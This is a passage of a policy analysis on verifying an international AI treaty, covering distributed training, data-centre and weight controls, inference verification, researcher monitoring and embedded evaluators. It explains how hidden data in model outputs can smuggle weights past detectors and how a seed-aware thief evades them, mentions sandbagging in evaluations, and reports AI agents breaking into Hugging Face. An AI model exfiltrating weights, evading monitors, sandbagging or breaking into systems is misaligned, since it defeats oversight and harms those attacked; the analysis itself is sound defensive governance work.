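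According to its developers, Covenant-72B was the largest run of this kind over ordinary internet connections as of March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s, trained a model with 72 billion weights and exchanged results after every 30 steps. Compression reduced each participant's message by a factor of more than 146, from nearly 290 gigabytes to about 2.

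The table compares it with three other runs over the internet. The training compute follows from the number of weights and tokens.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Open to anyone; 330 machines |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved only; up to 112 H100s |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved only |
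| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Open to anyone |

Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about half the strictest limit on training runs in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed (10²⁴ FLOP), and about a two-thousandth of the loosest (10²⁷). The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the usual way and released in 2023. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models also differed in their data and training methods.

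The best evidence on lost efficiency comes from *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), which describes training the model Pluralis-8B over 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics chips whose owners joined and left throughout. The run was 63 per cent as efficient as a conventional one on H100s, so it needed about 59 per cent more computing power for the same work.

A state would probably lose less, because it could use identical chips, its own fibre cables and reliable staff. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained its Gemini models across several data centres on its own fast network. Nobody has publicly shown a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 200 times the compute used for Covenant-72B, over ordinary internet connections. Even so, treaty drafters cannot safely assume that each training run takes place in a single building.

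The treaty would have to add up the capacity of linked sites, and inspectors would have to know which sites were linked. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the links. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a very slow connection to anything outside the group. The slow connection could carry a model's text answers but not the data that chips normally exchange during training. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

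Compression weakens this safeguard. If it lets training send only a small fraction of the usual data, the limit has to be set closer to what text answers require, and better compression could later make even that too high.

### Whether small sites matter

Limits on data centres can often tolerate a single site too small to find, because it would also be too slow to matter. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 1,000 H100s would need about eight years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and ten months for one of 10²⁵. But they could finish a run of 10²⁴ in a month, so a treaty with a limit that low could not ignore such a site.

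It is also weaker if a state can link several sites. If training across sites lost as much efficiency as Pluralis-8B did, 50 sites with 1,000 H100s each could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months. The state would need staff at every site and 50,000 unaccounted-for chips. If each site independently had a 5 per cent chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one was exposed would be 92 per cent. Chip records and informants would therefore still help detect the network, even if its individual buildings were hard to find.

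Speed also matters less to a violator when a treaty stops everyone else from training larger models. A hidden training run that takes two years could then give the violator a lead, whereas without the treaty the resulting model might already be obsolete.

Finally, sites can shrink without taking longer to do the same work. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, and chips 1.6 times as energy-efficient, work that now needs a 10-megawatt site would need only about 0.09 megawatts after three years. Satellites can usually find a 10-megawatt site, but the smaller one would look like an ordinary commercial building. Limits on data centres could be useful when a treaty begins, but controls on chips would have to replace them over time.

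### Cutting the power

Switching off the power at a declared site is the fastest way to control existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the operator can cut the supply to every chip in the building from a single point.

But the switch is on the host state's territory. Foreign inspectors can demand a shutdown and confirm it, but they cannot carry one out if the host's police remove them. A treaty could require the host to shut a site down within a day of a failed or refused inspection, so that the parties would not have to negotiate while a 90-day training run continued. If the host refused to shut the site down, the other parties would have clear warning, but the chips would still be running.

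Other states could stop those chips only by disabling, seizing or bombing the site. Each would be an act of force on another country's territory and could start a war. A strike could also end inspections at other sites, as happened in Iran after the attacks of June 2025. Governments may hesitate to declare their sites because the locations they give inspectors could be used to choose targets. Gathering chips into fewer buildings would make inspections easier but make each building a more valuable target.

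Even a successful strike on a data centre destroys only what is in the building. If the training run has finished, the operator may already have copied the model's weights to another site.

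## Model weights as the object

A stolen or hidden copy of a model has the same capabilities as the original. A treaty could govern the weights directly by restricting who may hold them and where, and by setting requirements that holders must meet before using or publishing them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sets out much of the case for governing model weights. Without trained weights, a model produces meaningless output. Rivals can often read about a model's design or reverse-engineer it, but they need thousands of chips and months of work to produce comparable weights. A thief would therefore take the weights, and could then more easily remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping with tasks such as making a chemical weapon.

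Weights are also more directly related to the treaty's goal than chips or training runs. Evaluators can test a finished model for dangerous abilities by running it, whereas they can only estimate what it might be able to do from the chips or training run used to make it.

### How big a model is

The size of the file is

number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers often store each weight in 16 bits (two bytes) and can round it to 8 or 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality.

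| Number of weights | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 200 GB | 100 GB | 50 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5 TB |
| 5 trillion | 10 TB | 5 TB | 2.5 TB |

Leading developers rarely publish these numbers, but even the largest model in the table would fit on three 4-terabyte portable drives. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send a terabyte abroad in about 13 minutes.

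Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold a one-terabyte model with room to spare. Those 16 chips would need 500 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The MIRI draft treaty would not cover a set of 16 H100s.

### Tests that a file fails

Weights fail the countability test because copying them costs almost nothing and there are no factory records of how many copies exist. They also fail the detectability test because a drive storing them in a safe needs no power and emits nothing.

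If inspectors kept a list of hashes of forbidden models, a cheat could easily evade it. Rounding the weights, training for one more step or reordering the model's internal units changes the file's hash while barely changing how the model behaves.

Nobody can prove that a model no longer exists. Inspectors who watch an operator erase a drive know only that one copy is gone. This problem also weakens a treaty's leverage over its members, because a state that receives weights as a reward for joining can keep them after it leaves. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues find that agreements to share knowledge depend mainly on whether the recipient can show that it will not misuse what it receives.

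Weights only partly pass the necessity test. Nobody can run a particular model without its weights, but a state that lacks them can train another model with similar abilities.

### The American control on weights

The January 2025 rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. It applied to closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, including any later fine-tuning. Officials used compute as a stand-in for capability, and chose that threshold partly because the weights of smaller models were already stored worldwide.

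The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to presume denial of licences to export weights to most destinations, because a single diversion could put a model permanently beyond control. An exception let companies based in the United States and 18 partner economies send weights to most of the world, though not to China, if the recipient took specified security measures. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

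Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, were exempt. The bureau knew of none that had been trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, and judged that for the time being the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. A published model stayed exempt if further training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of a reference amount of training, whichever was higher. A developer could therefore use 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train a published model to break into computers, and this would use no more than a quarter of the allowance.

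Closed models less capable than the best open one were also exempt, since a thief would have no reason to steal them. This exemption grew whenever someone published a better open model, so the rule would have stopped covering closed models at a given level of danger once an open model reached that level.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The administration objected to the whole rule, including its limits on chips, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about whether a control on weights could work.

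### The encryption precedent

The United States tried to control another kind of file in the 1990s. It treated strong encryption software as a munition, and from 1992 companies could easily export mass-market products only if the keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student tried them on idle computers and, after eight days, found the key to a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser.

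Meanwhile, stronger software spread without the companies' help. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which was legal to export, and volunteers in Europe later rebuilt a newer version of the program by scanning its printed code.

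American companies lobbied hard against the controls because foreign competitors could sell strong encryption and they could not. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that restrictions on publishing encryption source code violated free speech, although the court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing. Under this pressure, the government relaxed the controls in January 2000. It allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review, and lifted most restrictions on published source code.

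The encryption precedent is a strong argument against trying to recall published weights, but a weaker one against trying to protect closed weights. A skilled programmer could write encryption software from published mathematics, whereas reproducing a frontier model takes thousands of chips. Few organisations hold closed weights, and most of them want to keep the weights secret for commercial reasons.

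### Committing to a declared model

Inspectors cannot search the world for copies, but they can check facts about a model that a state has declared. One procedure, based on proposals by Scher and Thiergart, would work like this:

1. **Commitment.** The developer combines the weights with a secret random number and gives inspectors a hash of the result. This commits the developer to one file without revealing it.
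2. **Evaluation.** Outsiders test the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that runs only approved code and hides its data. The hardware confirms that the file matches the hash.
3. **Deployment.** The machines that serve customers confirm that they have loaded the same file.
4. **Spot checks.** Inspectors re-run a sample of the model's answers.

As with location checks, a government might be able to break the protection on existing chips. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates hardware-backed checks on inference as achievable in the near term and estimates that providers could meet a legal requirement for them within two to three years. However, it found that Google's and Amazon's model services did not offer these checks through their customer interfaces, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any such feature.

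### Checking which model answered

The spot checks matter because, as Kimpson and colleagues note, a power meter cannot confirm that the declared computation took place at all.

A model normally chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. An inspector with the same weights, prompt and seed should get almost the same answer, though rounding prevents a perfect match. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts, even with random choice switched off.

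Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how much higher the inspector's copy scores its own token than the one the operator reported. In their experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model almost perfectly from a version rounded to 4 bits. It was less reliable at detecting a small change in how randomly one model chose its words when the operator and the inspector used different chips.

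This method requires an inspector's machine to hold the weights, which a state may refuse to allow. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. Earlier versions were far too slow. One took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days.

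Newer methods need less computation because they guarantee less. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights that took 450 seconds on a graphics chip. The proof checks random samples of the work, and at the default settings an operator could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth would take about 6.6 times as many samples. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes proofs that take milliseconds but detect only a model that behaves substantially differently from the declared one. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the operator records and hashes the results passed between blocks of the model's layers, so that a customer can recompute one block in a trusted execution environment.

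A state could pass all these checks on its declared answers while running a different model on other chips in the same building.

### Watching what leaves the building

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to close this gap. Devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would hash all data passing through. Inspectors could later pick some of the hashes and ask the operator to produce the data behind them. A secure facility would then check that data against the declared work. If 0.1 per cent of the operator's records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

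The device would make the results of a hidden computation hard to send out, though it would not stop the computation itself. Cankaya and colleagues have designed it but not built it. They assume that someone also guards the building, because otherwise an employee could carry the results out on a drive.

The same approach could keep the weights themselves inside. Scher and Thiergart consider this a promising way to monitor every running copy of a model, because inspectors would then have to watch only the building that holds it. The model's answers still have to leave, however, and a compromised server can hide data in them by choosing between words that would be almost equally natural. The time needed to smuggle out a model this way is

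size of the weights ÷ (daily traffic × share of traffic that can carry hidden data)

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that re-running answers cut that share to less than 0.5 per cent for one model with 30 billion weights. It estimates that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. With ten times as much traffic, it would take about 20 days.

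The 2025 detector did less well in later tests. The original work had not specified when the detector should raise an alarm, so Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, set it to do so at the first token it classed as dangerous. The detector missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed, and raised an alarm on every matching stream of honest traffic.

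Their own monitor combines weak evidence from many responses. It keeps several scores that start at 1, and after each response it multiplies each score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if not, q is an upper estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. An alarm sounds when the average score reaches 200. If honest traffic stays like the traffic used to set q, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent.

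The monitor caught every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. A thief who knew the seed could hide data only where two words were nearly tied. On one model, such a thief leaked 0.03 bits per token for 250 responses without being detected. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens, or roughly nine months for a service that produces a trillion tokens a day. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that such a slow leak could still reveal small secrets.

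These experiments assume that the owner of the weights wants to keep them from getting out. Under a treaty, the owner may smuggle them out itself, and may have copied them before inspectors arrived. The method would therefore be most useful for models trained under monitoring from the start.

### Open-weight releases

Protecting closed weights delays the spread of an ability only until someone publishes a model that has it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months. With a three-month lag, a thief would gain little from a leak that took 200 days, because an open model would usually match the stolen one before the leak was complete.

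The lag depends partly on what developers choose to publish, and a treaty could regulate that choice. Publication is the easiest event involving weights to detect, because anyone can download the file and test it, but it is also irreversible. A treaty would therefore have to require notice and testing before release, with penalties large enough to deter developers from publishing first and accepting the consequences. A government could still leak a model anonymously and claim it was stolen.

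Restricting publication would also have drawbacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that open models let small groups study safety and build defences, and let governments examine risks for themselves. Open models also give countries without large clusters a capable model that no foreign company can switch off, so a ban might make those countries less willing to join a treaty.

### Copying a model through its answers

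A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. An outsider could collect similar examples through a public interface, and the American rule on weights did not restrict such interfaces.

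If those examples averaged 5,000 tokens, they would total about 16 gigabytes of text, while R1's weights take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. Training an existing model with 70 billion weights on the examples once would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in three days. A monitor that looks for data hidden in the model's answers would find none, because distillation trains on the answers themselves.

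Providers can limit how many questions each customer can ask, check customers' identities and look for suspicious patterns, but a state can spread its questions over many accounts. A model distilled from the answers will often be weaker than the original, especially on subjects the questions did not cover. A treaty can make distillation harder by requiring such precautions, but a rule that forbids only the transfer of weights would not apply to it.

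### A limit on capability instead

A treaty could avoid many of these problems by limiting what a model can do, however its developer made it. For example, it could forbid states from deploying a model that can plan and carry out an attack on a power grid without human help. Such a limit would cover distilled models and would not need revising each time training became more efficient. The American rule already compared models by capability, using a combination of common benchmarks to decide which closed models were weaker than the best open one.

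A test can show that a model has an ability but cannot easily show that it lacks one. If a model fails at a dangerous task in all of 300 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would produce ten successes on average. Better prompts, extra tools or more training might raise the rate further. Harack and colleagues also list sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability, as an open problem for evaluators.

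Baker and colleagues also point out that even if inspectors can verify that a model scored below an agreed limit on a test, someone still has to show that the test measures the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. States might argue for years about whether it does, whereas they can agree on how many chips are in a room.

A capability limit also takes effect late, because evaluators cannot test a model until it exists. If the treaty aims to prevent the model from being created, the violation is complete before they can find it. Capability tests are more useful as a condition for deploying or publishing a declared model.

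### Duties that still need weights

Some treaty aims require rules on weights even though nobody can count the copies. Stealing weights gets around a ban on large training runs, so a treaty would have to require states to protect the models they already have. RAND proposed a scale for such a requirement in 2024, and Rinberg and colleagues summarise it.

| Security level | Attacks that the protection could probably stop |
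|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the most capable hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Most of those organisations' top-priority operations |

A treaty between the United States and China would need to aim for SL5, because each country would be the most capable potential thief of the other's model weights. That also makes compliance hard to verify, since an inspector who learns how a laboratory protects its weights also learns how to attack those protections. Auditors from a country both sides trust could test the defences and report only whether they met the required level.

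Rules on publication and testing before deployment must also refer to weights, because evaluators need to know which file they are approving. Inspectors can enforce these rules for declared models by checking the committed hash and sampling the model's answers. If someone copies the weights outside this system, other states cannot recall the file, but they can punish whoever was responsible for the weights and try to deny the new holder the chips to run many copies.

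## Developers as the object

When a model's weights leak, other states will usually want to hold its developer responsible. A treaty could govern developers from the start by placing duties on the organisation that trains a model, as well as controls on the chips and files it uses.

Most frontier developers are legal persons, which means they can own property, sign contracts, hold licences and owe fines in their own name. A government laboratory may be part of a ministry and have no separate legal existence.

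Because companies do not sign treaties, states promise one another to control the companies under their jurisdiction, and each state then needs a domestic law, a regulator and penalties. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, for example, makes each state responsible for its country's activities in space, including those of private companies, which the state must authorise and continually supervise. Without a similar clause in an AI treaty, a government could claim that it had broken no promise when one of its companies carried out a forbidden training run.

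### The argument for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, argue that American rules on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Much of the danger comes from how a company works, and not from any single model.
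2. Measurable properties of a model, such as its training compute, are a poor guide to danger and soon go out of date.
3. Frontier developers are few and large, and they change more slowly than their models.
4. A regulator can identify them by something simple, such as annual spending.
5. The law should therefore apply to companies above a certain size and cover their risky activities as a whole.

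For the first premise, they imagine a company with two models. One can carry out long tasks on its own but lacks secret information about biological weapons. The other is much weaker but has that information. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but the two together could be. A company could also fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or let a foreign government steal a valuable training method. Rules about models would not cover either failure.

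Ball and Ramakrishnan's main evidence for the second premise is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which improved its answers by reasoning for longer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. They also list cases where nobody has settled what counts as training compute, such as failed runs that restart from an earlier point and models that keep learning while in use. They think a law that applied only to models with known dangerous abilities would be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

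On the third premise, they count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties could range from publishing safety information to constant inspection, as at nuclear power plants.

They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A medicine, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

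### Between rival states

The first two premises hold in any country. The other two depend on company accounts, courts and a government that wants to enforce its own rules, and a rival state may offer none of these.

Tracking spending is a poor way to find a government project. Renting 100,000 H100s for 90 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $430 million and provide about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A private company doing this would probably spend more than $1 billion a year, including staff and experiments. A ministry that already owned the chips could record the project as electricity and salaries in a classified budget.

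A developer could also split itself up, for example by dividing $3.2 billion of annual spending among four companies that spend $800 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. In a treaty between rival states, however, the state that keeps the ownership records may have arranged the split. A treaty could instead treat organisations as one developer if they share chips, staff, code or weights, but inspectors would need access to all the organisations to apply this test.

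Even an honest government may struggle to control its regulators. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors to protect their industries, until Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them. Officials in a province with a prized AI company would have similar motives to protect it.

China would have its own reasons to doubt American regulators. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 says that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out. Congress could still create a licence, but a treaty that required one would need a new American law.

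A treaty would not bind developers in countries that haven't joined it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone halted development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere.

Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves raise the objection that rules for the largest companies will miss dangerous models made by smaller ones. If training methods became three times as efficient each year and computing prices stayed the same, a $1 billion training run would cost about $37 million three years later. They admit they have no very good answer, and doubt that strict limits on who may hold powerful models would work without close international coordination.

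A treaty that governed only developers would cover the companies everyone already knows about. Finding a laboratory that a state had chosen to hide would require chip records or intelligence.

### How current laws find a developer

Existing laws put duties on developers, but most identify those developers by the amount of computation used for their models. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) compares the compute thresholds in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The table adds the financial tests and two proposals that did not become law.

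| Law or proposal | Compute trigger | Money trigger |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| European Union, AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by officials | None |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $100 million of training compute |
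| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law | None | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |

The revenue test in the two American laws exempts small companies that have trained a large model. It cannot help a regulator find a developer whose training compute is unknown. It would also exempt a state laboratory, which may have no revenue.

The European law defines a provider broadly enough to include public authorities. But it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the systems rival states would most want to check.

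The number of models above these thresholds is growing quickly. Sexton reports that at least 30 had passed the European threshold by June 2025, but probably only a handful had passed the American one. By 2030, a projected 357 models will have passed the European threshold and 239 the American one. Many of those models will no longer be at the frontier by then, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that a fixed compute threshold eventually covers too much.

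Both state laws require covered developers to report serious incidents and publish risk assessments, and both protect whistleblowers. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. A treaty could adopt these duties without the laws' coverage thresholds.

### What outsiders could confirm in 2026

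In 2026, American developers made several public promises about safety. These promises can be used to test how much an outsider can learn about a company that has agreed to be checked.

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced pauses in parts of their training. Such an announcement is hard to confirm from outside, because the chips can continue with other work. A cloud company could say whether its machines were busy, but if a site is still allowed some training, a power meter there could not show which run had stopped. An evaluator inside the developer could look for a gap in the dates of the run's saved weights, if the records were complete and genuine. Without such access, other governments would have to rely on the developer's own statement.

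On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies voluntarily agreed to four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026):

- technical controls on models during training and use, including measures to stop them from hacking other systems
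- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The outside evaluator is the only layer that does not belong to the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply while checking quite different things.

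A former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States judges the accord by that committee's legal standard, which requires agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the official objects that the companies only "believe" each of them "should" adopt the controls. They use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly. This reading is a little harsh, since the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* also states that each company is committed to the controls. But the commitment has no legal force, and Trump called it "morally binding".

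In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. A month later, Anthropic began giving this access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

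In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that METR's six-person team is too small to audit a frontier developer. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each assessor the resources it considers necessary for a particular task. For example, METR can examine saved versions of the model and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Apollo has six people at the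 company for four months.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published findings, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how the removals affect its conclusions.

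These arrangements also caused friction with staff. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Nobody has settled who should pay evaluators or how much access they should have, according to the report.

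Companies can evidently admit outsiders quickly when they want to. But each company chose its evaluators, agreed their terms and can decline to renew the arrangement. A Chinese government reading METR's report would have to trust that METR, Anthropic and the American government had not rigged the result. A treaty would need evaluators whom both sides approved and neither the company nor its government could dismiss. Those evaluators would also see information that Anthropic says it cannot publish, such as details of its computing and training, so this is one of the most intrusive checks a treaty could require.

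### Researchers and their work

A treaty can also govern the people who know how to build frontier models and the research they do. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computing power it needs
- ways to spread training over many sites or evade the treaty's thresholds
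- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. An international body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under monitoring.

The reason for these restrictions is that a fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A treaty based on the average rate of progress could fail after a single such discovery, with little warning.

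They consider the restrictions verifiable because few people have the necessary skills. They counted 2,708 contributors named in six companies' technical papers and roughly doubled that number to allow for companies that publish no such lists.

| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | About 70,000 |
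| Employees of the main chip companies | About 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions, perhaps tens of millions |

The number of interviewers needed depends on which group is monitored. If one interviewer can conduct 100 careful interviews a year, interviewing 5,000 people every quarter would take 200 interviewers. Interviewing the 70,000 people who attend conferences equally often would take 2,800. The international chemical weapons inspectorate has roughly 100 inspectors for all its work.

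Inspectors could also watch where researchers work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and inferred that they were working on a bomb. If a hundred leading AI researchers left their jobs and stopped publishing, a rival would have reason to ask where they had gone. The draft treaty would let the United States and China interview such researchers, monitor their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

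It would also allow the researcher's own government to oversee interviews, to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. But an official in the room may discourage honest answers. Before the 2003 Iraq war, many Iraqi scientists refused to speak to UN inspectors unless an official was present or the interview was recorded.

Whistleblowers can report without waiting for an interview. The draft offers them anonymous channels, asylum for themselves and their families, and protection from retaliation, and it cancels any contract that forbids them to speak. If each member of a secret project independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be about 87 per cent for a project of 200 people and 18 per cent for a project of 20. A government could cut each person's chance to 0.1 per cent by choosing loyal staff and watching their families, which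 would reduce the chance of a report from the 200-person project to about 18 per cent.

Under the draft, a report can lead to an inspection only by consensus of an executive council whose first two members are the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of itself, although a veto would deepen the other's suspicion.

The restrictions would also limit freedom of research and speech. They would cover work that is legal and widely taught today, and require governments to keep track of people who have done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They cite American precedents for secrecy, including the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which classifies certain nuclear information from the moment anyone creates it. American courts have never settled whether the Constitution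 allows the government to classify private research this way. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

Scher and colleagues reply that restricting research is normally a bad idea but the alternative is worse, because a superintelligence could kill everyone or give a handful of people unrivalled power. This will persuade only those who already think superintelligence is that dangerous and may come soon. An authoritarian government could also use its list of researchers for other purposes. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, openness and multilateral control as safeguards, but citizens of such a state could do little to enforce them.

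Paying AI developers to do other work may be less objectionable than surveilling them. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. A treaty could fund similar jobs for AI researchers whose projects it ended.

Monitoring developers would also be difficult. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large projects, but concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Counting researchers also becomes less informative as AI systems do more of the research. Sexton reports that AI wrote nearly all the code of two recent AI products, Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex. Writing code is only part of research, but a small secret team with capable models may eventually do work that once needed hundreds of people.

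### What hardware cannot show

Developers hold information that counting chips or operations cannot provide. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use and what staff do after an alarm. Its example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before the final version of a model existed, so tests of that version could not have caught it.

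Incident reports would warn other states of such failures. A chip registry would have shown nothing unusual during the break-in. A duty to report is hard to enforce when only the developer knows what happened, but an evaluator with access to internal records could check the reports against them.

Records and interviews can also help establish intent. Suppose inspectors find that a training run used 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the limit was 10²⁶. The engineers may have misjudged how efficiently their chips would run, or the company may have planned to break the limit and falsified its declaration. The amount of computation is the same in both cases, but inspectors could learn from internal messages which happened. Other states would have reason to respond differently to a mistake than to a deliberate violation.

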